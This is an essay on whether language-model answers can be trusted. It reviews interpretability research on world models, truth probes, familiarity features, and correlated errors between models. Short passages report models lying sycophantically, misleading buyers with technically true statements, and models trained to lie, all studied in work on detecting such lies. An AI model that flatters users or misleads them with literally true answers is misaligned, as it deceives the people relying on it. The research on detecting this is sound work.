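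The distinction between a world model and local rules is also less sharp than it sounds. When Vafa and colleagues trained their Othello networks further to output the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that still had the right legal moves. They took this to suggest that networks group together boards with the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the random-walks network, where intersections with the same legal turns usually have similar vectors. That network still has a detailed map, and the grouping makes the map safer to use, because when the network confuses two similar intersections, the turn it produces is often legal at both.

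### Training on a different set of rules

Othello-GPT was trained only on games that followed the rules of Othello, so learning to predict them was much the same as learning the truth about the game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) separated the two by training networks on altered games. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. A network trained on ordinary Othello scored 0.995 for predicting legal moves, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A network trained only on the variant scored 0.988 on its own game, and linear probes could recover the board state from both networks.

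This experiment changed the rules that generated the training games, which patching a trained network cannot do. The predictions changed too, so they depended on those rules. But a person who wanted to know the rules of ordinary Othello would get wrong answers from the second network, and could not detect the errors by checking whether the network was internally consistent.

Chawla and colleagues also trained a network on equal numbers of games of both kinds. Many openings are legal in both games but lead to different boards. Suppose an opening is equally likely to come from either game, and ordinary Othello allows four next moves while the variant allows five, with three moves in common. The best prediction gives each shared move a probability of

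0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 1/5 = 22.5%.

The move that is legal only in ordinary Othello gets a probability of 12.5%, and each of the two that are legal only in the variant gets 10%. This calculation does not depend on which game is the real one. The researchers found that the network used largely the same board representation for both games. They could control which rules it applied to an ambiguous opening by editing the activations that represented which game was being played.

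General language models learn from text that contains both facts and falsehoods, and nobody has a complete list of the facts to compare with their activations. Researchers can still test them on small problems with known answers. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4, now an old model, puzzles about the seating of three people. It solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

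A perfectly consistent model could still be wrong about Orvane. If it wrongly puts the head office in Lyon, it may also give Lyon's region and nearest airport, and all three answers will be false.

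## Internal signals of truth and familiarity

Some researchers have looked inside general-purpose language models for a signal that marks statements as true, on any topic. Others have looked for one that marks names as familiar, because models often invent answers about people and things that rarely appear in their training texts. Either signal could help someone who has no other way to check an answer.

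### A direction for true statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They used templates to write thousands of short statements. One set states which countries cities are in, another translates Spanish words, and two compare numbers using "larger than" or "smaller than". Other sets insert "not" or join two statements with "and" or "or". They kept the statements simple because they wanted to study how the models represent truth, not how many facts the models have learned.

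Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to choose which activations to probe. One prompt gave two labelled examples and then asked whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true or false. They copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". In the 13-billion-parameter model, this moved the answer towards "TRUE" at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. The activations at the name probably identify the city, and those at the end of the prompt encode the answer. Those at the statement's last word and full stop could carry information about whether the statement is true, so they trained their probes there.

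Their simplest probe uses the direction

θ = (average activation for true statements) − (average activation for false statements)

and classifies a statement by how far its activation extends along θ. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked how much of this the wording could explain. A classifier that had only the words of the statements, and no activations, scored 0.49 on the same transfer, which is no better than guessing. The published probes scored 0.97.

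### Making the model treat false statements as true

To test whether the models use this direction, Marks and Tegmark gave them Spanish translations to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added θ to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it for true ones. They scaled θ so that, according to the probe, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. They then measured how much this changed the difference between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE", using the same normalised scale as in activation patching. An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse when θ is subtracted from true statements.

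| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

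These effects are large for directions that mostly came from statements about other subjects. A direction can classify well without having large effects. When the direction from cities was found with logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a probe, it classified the translations about as accurately, but its effects in the 13-billion-parameter model were only 0.13 and 0.19.

The last row is a control, because a model trained to predict text might represent how likely a statement is, and true statements are often more likely than false ones. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that stated no facts and ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on some sets where truth and probability diverge. For example, after "The city of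 Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although "France" makes the statement false.

This is good evidence that the truth probes respond to more than likelihood. The interventions are less convincing because they used only the ordinary Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood almost coincide. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the likelihood direction made false statements look true about as well as the "larger than" direction did, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. Negated translations, where the correlation between truth and likelihood is −0.89, would have been a harder test.

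### What else could a truth probe detect?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that an earlier kind of truth probe failed on negated statements. They rebuilt the probe for a LLaMA model with about 30 billion weights, training it on some topics and testing it on others. It classified between 69% and 97% of ordinary statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated scientific facts and 43% to 56% of negated statements about companies. Adding negated statements from one of these two topics to the training data raised accuracy on the other to only between 53% and 63%.

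A probe that scores well below 50% has learned a feature whose correlation with truth reverses between the training and test data. Marks and Tegmark suggest that one such feature could be close association, as between Paris and France.

| Statement | Is it true? | Are the two places closely associated? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
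| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

A probe that detects association would get the first two right and the last two wrong. Training on all four removes the correlation between association and truth, which is probably why Marks and Tegmark's probes improved when trained on statements together with their opposites.

Later tests support this account. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on the simplest factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10 they classified negated statements almost exactly backwards, and they transferred well only from the middle layers onwards. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that the published probes trained on "larger than" alone scored 0.07 on "smaller than" in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The classifier that used only wording scored 0. A large number at the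 start of a sentence tends to make "larger than" true and "smaller than" false, so a rule learned from one set fails on the other.

Researchers can solve much of the negation problem by choosing a suitable layer and training the probe on statements and their opposites. Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection is harder to meet. Instead of truth itself, a probe might detect that a statement is both true and commonly believed, that it is easy to verify online, or that textbooks assert it. People can only label statements whose truth they can determine, and for those statements these properties nearly always coincide with truth. Marks and Tegmark accept that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

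Contrast-Consistent Search trains a probe without labels by requiring only that its outputs be consistent. For a pair such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", the two probabilities should add up to 1, and neither should be close to one half. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this, the probes met both requirements but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At one layer, the average output was 0.99 for sentences without "not" and 0.01 for sentences with it, so the probe had learned to detect negation.

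They also show that no requirement of this kind can single out truth. For any statement *x* and any property *P*,

Pr(*x* is true and has *P*) + Pr(*x* is false or lacks *P*) = 1.

If *P* is "most people believe it", a probe for statements that are both true and popular is just as consistent as a probe for true ones. To tell the two probes apart, a researcher needs statements they know to be true but unpopular, or popular but false. Slocum and colleagues came close to such a test when they implanted false claims by training on documents, and their probe missed the most plausible of those claims.

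### Different kinds of falsehood

Someone relying on a chatbot also needs the signal to work when the chatbot is misleading her. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements, and on several kinds of lying. The probes transferred well between most of these but failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells the user what she seems to want to hear. A probe trained on all the types performed well, so a general truth direction exists. But directions specific to one type controlled the models' outputs more effectively, and training after the initial stage moved the models' representation of sycophantic lying further from those of the other types.

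This weakens the case for relying on a probe trained on statements about cities. If a user insists on a false diagnosis and the chatbot agrees, the user needs the probe to detect the error, but it may fail to. Training on sycophantic examples helps, but someone has to anticipate each kind of lie and collect examples of it.

Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some open models also reliably mislead without saying anything false. For example, a seller's chatbot might answer a question about a car's accident history with "It passed its inspection last month". A probe that correctly classified this sentence as true would give the buyer no warning.

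Probes may also need more than two classes. A probe that can only output "true" or "false" has to assign one of them even to a statement about a person who never appeared in the training texts. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing probes rest on flawed assumptions, and propose one with more than two classes.

Questioning a model may detect lies better than reading its activations. In 2025, Anthropic trained models to lie and then asked them whether their own statements were truthful. Their answers separated lies from truthful statements with an average AUROC of 0.82. The study's best method, which put a question to a model with extra training in honesty, reached 0.88.

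### Features for known and unknown names

A signal of familiarity would indicate only whether the model has learned anything about the subject of a question, not whether its answer is true.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and tested the models on facts about each one. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders to split the activations at the end of each name into features, and scored every feature by

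separation = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it).

A feature that activates on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown names would score 0.85. The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and to the film *12 Angry Men*, while another responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. These activated the "unknown" features more often and the "known" features less often.

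The researchers then asked a chat version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights 100 questions about unknown names. The unmodified model declined to answer some of them. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline almost all of them, and strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly fewer than the unmodified model did. For example, the unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature. It declined a question about a famous player when they strengthened the "unknown" feature. The effects were similar but weaker in a Gemma model with 9 billion weights and in Llama 3.1 8B.

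The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, so they may well have produced states that don't normally occur in the model. In another experiment, which didn't add these large vectors, the researchers changed the weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction. The model then declined far fewer questions, which is better evidence that the unaltered model uses this direction when it declines.

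The features also affect how the model recalls facts. The attention heads that copy facts from a name to the end of the prompt attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known names, so the feature seems to block the recall of facts as well as cause refusals.

### A default refusal in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. They approximated its feed-forward layers with a substitute whose 30 million features are easier to interpret, traced which features led to an answer, and tested the result by intervening in the original model.

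When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replies that it has no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations with a user. Features for known names and known answers suppress this group. A question about Michael Jordan activates the known-name and known-answer features, so the default refusal is weak and Claude answers "Basketball".

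Strengthening the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made Claude name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it give replies such as "Hypothetical". Contrary to expectation, strengthening the features for unknown names did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

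The two studies used different models and different ways of splitting activations into features, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that a familiarity signal exists. They are not fully independent, however, because both represent activations with a small number of active features and both relied on strong interventions. Agreement on the details of the mechanism would be weaker evidence.

### A familiar name and an unfamiliar fact

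When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" features from the question about Jordan were active, though more weakly, and they suppressed the default refusal even though Claude had apparently not learned the answer. When the researchers weakened these features substantially, Claude eventually declined to answer.

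"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also describes asking Claude to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of its own authors. Claude declined, although he has written some, because the features for known answers were inactive. The signal can therefore lead Claude to decline a question that has a good answer, or to answer one without knowing the answer.

It is unclear how often invented answers arise this way. The Karpathy case is a single example, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

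Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that is more useful to a user because it helps predict whether an answer is right. They took questions that a chat version of Gemma had answered and looked for features whose activity just before the answer differed between right and wrong answers. The best one also responds to ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a police statement that does not reveal someone's condition. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. This is useful, but not obviously better than sampling several answers and computing their semantic entropy.

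### What a familiar name is worth

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and that a researcher reads the familiarity signal for each one. These are invented numbers.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal marks the name as familiar | 540 | 60 | 90% |
| Signal marks the name as unfamiliar | 40 | 360 | 10% |

Before reading the signal, she should give an answer a 58% chance of being right. A familiar name has a likelihood ratio of (540/580) / (60/420) ≈ 6.5, which raises that chance to 90%. An unfamiliar name lowers it to 10%. Such a signal would give her good reason to distrust some answers and some reason to trust others.

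In practice, the benefit would be smaller because a chat model already declines many questions about unfamiliar names. The questions it does answer are mostly about familiar names, which leaves fewer unfamiliar ones for the signal to detect.

It also depends on the kind of question. Suppose the researcher asks for the head offices of 100 companies, 20 of which have moved since the training texts were written. The signal marks all 100 names as familiar, including the 20 for which the model gives the old address. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the chance that an answer is right stays at 80%. Orvane, the furniture company that moved from Lyon to Lille, would be one of the 20, since its name is familiar from texts written before the move.

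A truth probe would presumably classify "Orvane has its head office in Lyon" as true, because the activations it reads depend on the same texts as the answer. Its agreement with the answer would therefore probably add almost no evidence.

Both sets of experiments used facts from outside the models to label the data and score the results. Lists of cities, Spanish vocabulary and arithmetic determined which statements were true, and Wikidata determined which names counted as known. But the interventions changed only the models. The song titles come closest to testing whether a signal tracks outside facts, because their release dates determined whether the models could have learned about them. Even there, the signal tracked whether the training texts were likely to contain a song, rather than whether any statement about it was true.

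### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that describing a truth direction as the model's beliefs, or a familiarity feature as its awareness of what it knows, requires evidence from behaviour in many different situations.

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions in 2024 for counting an internal representation as a belief. The representation should usually be accurate, fit with the system's other representations, work the same way across subjects, and help produce the system's outputs. Friedman and Duede object that a different state, which the philosopher Michael Bratman called acceptance, can satisfy much the same conditions. Someone who accepts a claim treats it as a sufficient basis for action, whether or not she believes it. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is honest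 and still refuse to lend him money.

Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly stable from one situation to the next, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. An observer can tell which one a person has by varying the evidence and the stakes and watching how the person responds. When a probe is trained on isolated sentences labelled "true" or "false", its data doesn't show how responses change with evidence or stakes. Friedman and Duede suggest varying a model's training and instructions, the kind of request, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it retains.

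An example from neuroscience involves weakly electric fish, which change their electric fields when they meet so that the fields do not interfere. Researchers first mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised that prey produce narrower signals only after observing how the fish catch prey. When they used those narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

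The experiments on truth and familiarity measure some behaviour, in the form of labels and refusals, but these are narrow tests. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew each name, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the familiarity features changed this only slightly, although the same kind of feature strongly affects whether Gemma declines a question. The claim that Gemma has a feature that controls refusal is therefore well supported, but showing that Gemma knows what it doesn't know would require its refusals to agree with its answers about its own knowledge.

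Friedman and Duede go too far if they mean that behaviour should always be the main evidence. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that anything in a prompt can influence the answer, so asking a model in different ways does not reveal a view that is independent of the prompt. In the Karpathy case, Claude named the paper without any sign of doubt. The evidence that it was guessing was that its "known" features were weakly active, and that it refused to answer when the researchers weakened them further.

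A researcher could combine the two kinds of evidence by asking the model for Orvane's address in a quiz, then having it send the company a legal notice with a search tool available. If the model answered "Lyon" in the quiz but looked up the address before sending the notice, it would be treating "Lyon" as good enough for the quiz but not for the notice. The researcher could then check whether the truth probe's output or the activation of the familiarity features differed between the two tasks. If neither did, both would be poor guides to when the model relies on stored information.

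## Whether the model is the specimen or the instrument

When a biologist looks at a blood platelet through a microscope, the platelet is the specimen and the microscope is the instrument. A language model can be either, depending on what someone wants to find out. A researcher who asks how GPT-2 chooses the name "Mary" is studying GPT-2, so the model is her specimen. A customer who asks a chatbot where Orvane has its head office wants to learn about a furniture company, so the company is the specimen and the model is the instrument.

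Interpretability researchers mostly treat the model as the specimen. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as the study of model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations of neural networks. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), such an explanation should be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a continuous chain of causes and make testable predictions. An explanation of how a model arrives at a false answer can meet all four requirements.

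On this reading, patching an activation serves much the same purpose as Hacking's needle. The researcher intervenes on the model she is studying and checks whether it responds as she expected. If she has accounted for self-repair and unnatural activations, she has good reason to believe what she finds about the model.

For the customer, removing an attention head is more like taking a lens out of the microscope, because it changes the instrument and not Orvane. The needle was convincing because it moved part of the cell and the image changed to match. The equivalent test here would be to move the head office and see whether the model's answer changed too.

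Questions about text in the prompt are different, because the prompt can contain the facts in question.

| Question | Specimen | What would act on the specimen |
|---|---|---|
| How does GPT-2 choose "Mary"? | GPT-2 | Patching or removing its heads |
| Does the contract in this prompt allow early termination? | The text of the contract | Deleting or rewriting the clause |
| Where is Orvane's head office? | Orvane | Moving the office |

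Like the biologist, someone who pastes a contract into a language model can therefore delete the termination clause and check whether the answer changes. This test cannot show whether he pasted in the version that the parties signed.

### Turning the eyepiece

A good reply to this contrast is that microscopists alter their instruments too, to help them decide what to believe about a specimen. A dark speck might be part of the cell or dirt on a lens. Southern Illinois University's *Introduction to your microscope* recommends moving the slide and turning the eyepiece to see which one the speck moves with. Micrographia, a website for microscopists, recommends turning each optical component separately to see whether the speck turns too. UT Austin's *Cleaning the Eye Pieces of the Microscope* starts by having a second person look, because the speck may be a floater in the first person's eye.

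Turning a microscope's eyepiece distinguishes dirt on the eyepiece from part of the cell, because the dirt moves with the eyepiece while the image of the cell stays still. A researcher could run a comparable test on a model by changing something that should not affect the right answer and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

Suppose the customer writes, "I'm fairly sure Orvane is in Lyon. Where is its head office?" and the model answers "Lyon". A researcher then removes a direction in activation space that she has found to carry the user's opinion. If the answer changes to "Lille", the customer's remark was probably responsible for "Lyon". If the answer stays the same, she has some reason to rule out that explanation.

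She can measure how informative this is by trying the removal on questions with known answers. Suppose 95% of right answers survive it but only 60% of wrong ones do, and the model is right 80% of the time. An answer that survives has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60 ≈ 1.6, which raises its chance of being right to 86%. An answer that changes has a ratio of 0.05/0.40 = 0.125, which lowers the original answer's chance to 33%. So an experiment on the instrument can give evidence about the world, provided someone has checked the experiment against facts from outside the model.

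The test is less reliable on a model than on a microscope, because self-repair can hide the influence of the user's opinion, and unnatural activations can change the answer for unrelated reasons.

She also needs to know which alterations would not change a true answer. A microscopist knows that turning a well-made eyepiece should not move the cell in view. Similarly, reordering the neurons in a network's feed-forward layer, along with their weights, does not affect any output. But this preserves false answers as well as true ones, so it cannot help her tell them apart.

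*Removing dust-specks and other artifacts from digital images*, from the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh, describes another method, used for photographs of microscopic specimens. The photographer takes a second picture of the background without the specimen, then divides the original image by it. Dust in the microscope affects both pictures equally, so the division removes it. A researcher could similarly ask a model for the head office of "the company" without naming one, then divide each city's probability when the question names Orvane by its probability when the question names no company. In this invented example, only three cities are possible.

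| City | Orvane | No company named | Ratio | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 45% | 60% | 0.75 | 21% |
| Lyon | 40% | 20% | 2.00 | 57% |
| Lille | 15% | 20% | 0.75 | 21% |

The correction removes a general preference for Paris that has nothing to do with Orvane. But it also wrongly puts Lyon in the lead, because the outdated association with Lyon is tied to the company's name, which the blank question doesn't contain. Similarly, someone looking at an old slide can turn the eyepiece to establish that the cell is on the slide, but this doesn't show that the living tissue still looks like that.

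### Thermometers, simulations and neural networks

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) asks what justifies scientists in relying on neural networks. He assumes that this reliance can be justified and argues that the justification is of a new kind.

He does not think a good test record is enough. Networks that do equally well on test data can behave very differently in use, and events that look rare in the test data may be fairly common in the world. Because scientists cannot read a network's rules off its weights, they can rarely say under what conditions it will keep performing well.

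We have reasons to trust a Geiger counter beyond its track record. Radiation entering the tube frees an electron from a gas, that electron frees others, and the device detects the resulting charge. This process is physically necessary as long as the voltage is high enough. Users do not need to understand it. People relied on litmus, mercury thermometers and telescopes long before anyone could explain them. Duede, largely agreeing with Hacking, thinks they were justified because they had good reason to believe that a continuous physical process connected the instrument to what it measured.

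A computer simulation of a double pendulum has no such connection to a pendulum. Scientists trust it because they have good grounds for its equations and know when its approximation methods work. They could in principle do the whole calculation by hand.

Duede argues that networks fit neither description. A network's output is a mathematical function of its input, not the product of a direct causal connection with the world. Scientists know how the network multiplies and adds numbers, but not what high-level rules it has learned, so they cannot justify those rules or say where they apply.

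Trusting a network also differs from trusting an expert, who can lay out her evidence and reasoning for others to examine. Duede argues that even if a network had reasons, people using the techniques available when he wrote could only guess at them by estimating how the output would change if the input were different.

### A causal route through documents

The claim that networks lack a causal connection to the world is hard to accept when their inputs are measurements. When a network classifies a photograph of a mole, light from the skin reaches a camera, the camera produces pixel values, and the network calculates its output from them. A digital thermometer also calculates its reading from an electrical signal, and nobody concludes that it lacks a causal connection to the temperature. Duede can fairly reply that engineers understand the thermometer's calculation and not the network's, but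 this reply rests on his argument about unknown rules rather than on a missing causal connection.

A language model that answers from memory has a longer connection to the facts, through its training texts and its weights. Every step is causal, but no physical law guarantees that a journalist will write "Lille" when the office is in Lille. The connection also stops when training ends, so the weights are more like a photograph than a thermometer. A photograph of a street can be excellent evidence of how the street looked that day but poor evidence of how it looks now.

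Live documents can restore the connection between a company's location and the chatbot's answer. Suppose the chatbot has a search tool and opens an official register of companies. When Orvane moves to Lille, someone files the new address, the register changes, and the chatbot's next prompt contains "Lille". The answer can then change without any change to the weights.

A researcher could test this on companies that move, provided she checked that the model uses the register and does not repeat a city from its training. To check this, she could change the address on the retrieved page to Nantes and see whether the answer changes, or use patching to find out whether the answer depends on activations at the address. These experiments are valuable because they test whether the model's answer depends on the register, which is part of the reason to trust it. The rest of the reason comes from outside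 the model, from the people who keep the register and the rules that require companies to update it.

Duede is right that a language model is not a physical instrument in his strict sense, but the difference is smaller than he suggests. People who used mercury thermometers without a theory of heat tested them to find out where the readings were reliable. Researchers can do the same for a model's answers, which depend on documents people wrote. Unlike mercury's rate of expansion, though, the habits of the journalists and clerks who write those documents may change.

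### Rules found inside networks since 2022

Duede's argument about unknown rules is more clearly dated. He wrote that the existence of high-level rules in networks that people can understand was merely asserted. In his account, interpretability researchers worked on a "local" understanding of how a model responds to particular inputs. They used methods such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output.

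Researchers have since found counterexamples. Wang and colleagues understood how GPT-2 chooses "Mary" well enough to predict sentences it would get wrong. Knowing where a procedure fails is part of what Duede asked for. The representation of the board in Othello-GPT and the map in the network trained on random taxi routes also apply to many inputs, including unfamiliar ones.

These successes are narrow, however. Lindsey and colleagues' method gave satisfying insight into only a minority of the prompts they tried with Claude. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) still treats how to divide a network into parts as an open problem, and asks whether researchers should look for a single correct division. Duede's argument still holds for a general-purpose chatbot taken as a whole, though no longer for every network.

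A complete set of rules would not always be enough either. If researchers showed that a model answers questions about train times by a correct procedure for adding minutes, they could trust its additions for untested times, because arithmetic guarantees the result. If they showed that it answers questions about head offices by retrieving the city that its training texts most often linked to the company, they would understand the procedure equally well, but no principle guarantees that the city is right. Simulations have the same limitation, since a scientist who knows exactly which equations a program solves still needs a reason to believe the equations.

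Duede is more hopeful about interpretability at the end of his paper. He says the techniques are not yet robust and often can't provide the justification scientists need, but he also calls them a promising new way to obtain it. With these techniques, scientists use observation and experiment to study their own methods of learning about the world, as they ordinarily study the world itself.

This is a good description of what has happened since. It also partly reconciles the two readings, because a person can treat a model as a specimen for a while to use it better as an instrument. Microscopists do this when they test a microscope on a lettered grid.

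### Evidence that connects a model to its target

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, separates questions about how a model works from questions about the thing it models. Her example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the closest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated. The model shows how mild preferences *could* segregate a city. Tracking every coin would not show that such preferences had segregated any real city, and researchers had to study real populations to find even limited evidence that they had.

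Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target. She compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles, and doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so the link is strong.

Another, called Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical conditions. It was more accurate than competing methods but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its designers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes in routine check-ups, so having had a test reveals little. That suggests the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests and is less closely linked to the disease itself.

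The link is weakest for a network that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man 91% of the time, and a gay woman from a straight woman 83% of the time. Its designers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But many of the features it used reflected grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones.

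Sullivan is writing about understanding, and a prediction can be reliable without providing any. If doctors order more tests when they suspect a disease, the number of tests may predict the disease well. But the prediction would get worse if doctors changed their habits, and someone who knew only its past accuracy would have no warning.

She argues that opening the black box further would add little to our understanding of the disease. Her argument somewhat undervalues experiments on the model. She accepts that saliency maps can reveal when a classifier tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, and an intervention could test the suspicion about Deep Patient more directly. A researcher could add several routine tests with normal results to a patient's record and see whether the predicted risk rises. If it does, the network uses the number of tests. The researcher would then need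 to study doctors and patients to find out how well that number indicates disease.

Žliobaitė, in *AI in Science* (2026), argues that part of the uncertainty comes from the instrument itself. A traditional instrument converts observations into measurements by a fixed rule that its makers chose on physical grounds. A learned instrument gets its rule from training, so the training data and the way its designers score errors become part of the measuring procedure. Two systems with the same name and specification may differ in their data or updates, so a second laboratory may fail to repeat a result even if the original experiment was sound. Calibration may also hold only for data similar to the data used to calibrate the instrument.

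Žliobaitė also doubts that explaining why a model produced an output does much to show that the measurement is valid. She mainly criticizes tools that highlight influential features, but patching has the same limitation when the fault lies in the training texts. If those texts are part of the instrument, though, inspecting them is a way of inspecting the instrument. Someone who found that every article about Orvane dated from before the move would have good reason to distrust "Lyon" without doing any patching.

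### Four tests and one set of weights

Suppose a researcher rewords the question about Orvane, removes some attention heads, patches some activations and reads a probe, and every result points to Lyon. If she concludes that the model associates Orvane with Lyon, the results support one another. They can do so even though they all come from the same network, because the network is what she is studying, just as the slice of platelet was what both microscopes examined.

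If she uses the four results to conclude that Orvane is in Lyon, they have the same weakness as the answers to ten paraphrases of one question. They all depend on the same weights and training texts, so the last three add almost no evidence beyond the first.

Asking a different company's model looks like a better check. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

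| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models made the same errors more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture, and also when they were more accurate. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for having the same developer. The models are now old, but if the pattern continues, better models will be less useful as checks on one another.

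Some of this agreement may not come from shared training. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others. If three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of errors, two models that err independently will still choose the same one 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. All 37 chose the same answer on one question, and 36 did on six others, which the paper attributes to flaws in the test. The figures therefore probably overstate how far the models share misconceptions.

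For someone deciding whether to believe an answer, the frequency of shared errors matters more than their cause. The invented cases below involve two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, and they use the 60% figure from Helm.

| How the models err | Both right | Same wrong answer | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, choosing wrong options at random | 64% | 1.3% | 98% |
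| Independently, but with the same wrong option 60% of the time | 64% | 2.4% | 96% |
| Same option 60% of the time, and both wrong on 12% of questions instead of 4% | 72% | 7.2% | 91% |

The models' tendency to fail on the same questions reduces the value of their agreement more here than their tendency to choose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues' measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't capture how often they fail together. Even in the last row, a second model's agreement raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 91%, so asking another model is still useful.

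Adding many more models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a user could not have told which one.

Shared errors also affect how one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted mistakes that it also made. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, sometimes marking their right answers as wrong.

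### Agreement with human readers

People can instead check a model against human judgments. In *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, Pita (2026) examined how much a model's agreement with those judgments establishes, using AMALIA, a 9-billion-weight model that Portugal released in July 2026 for European Portuguese. Social scientists might have AMALIA classify people's writing to measure what those people value.

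The test used 748 Reddit posts, translated from English. Human readers had already marked whether each one expressed the moral value of "authority". A post does so if it takes a stance on obedience, hierarchy or tradition, or judges whether someone in power is fit to hold it. Mentioning a president or disagreeing with a president's policy is not enough.

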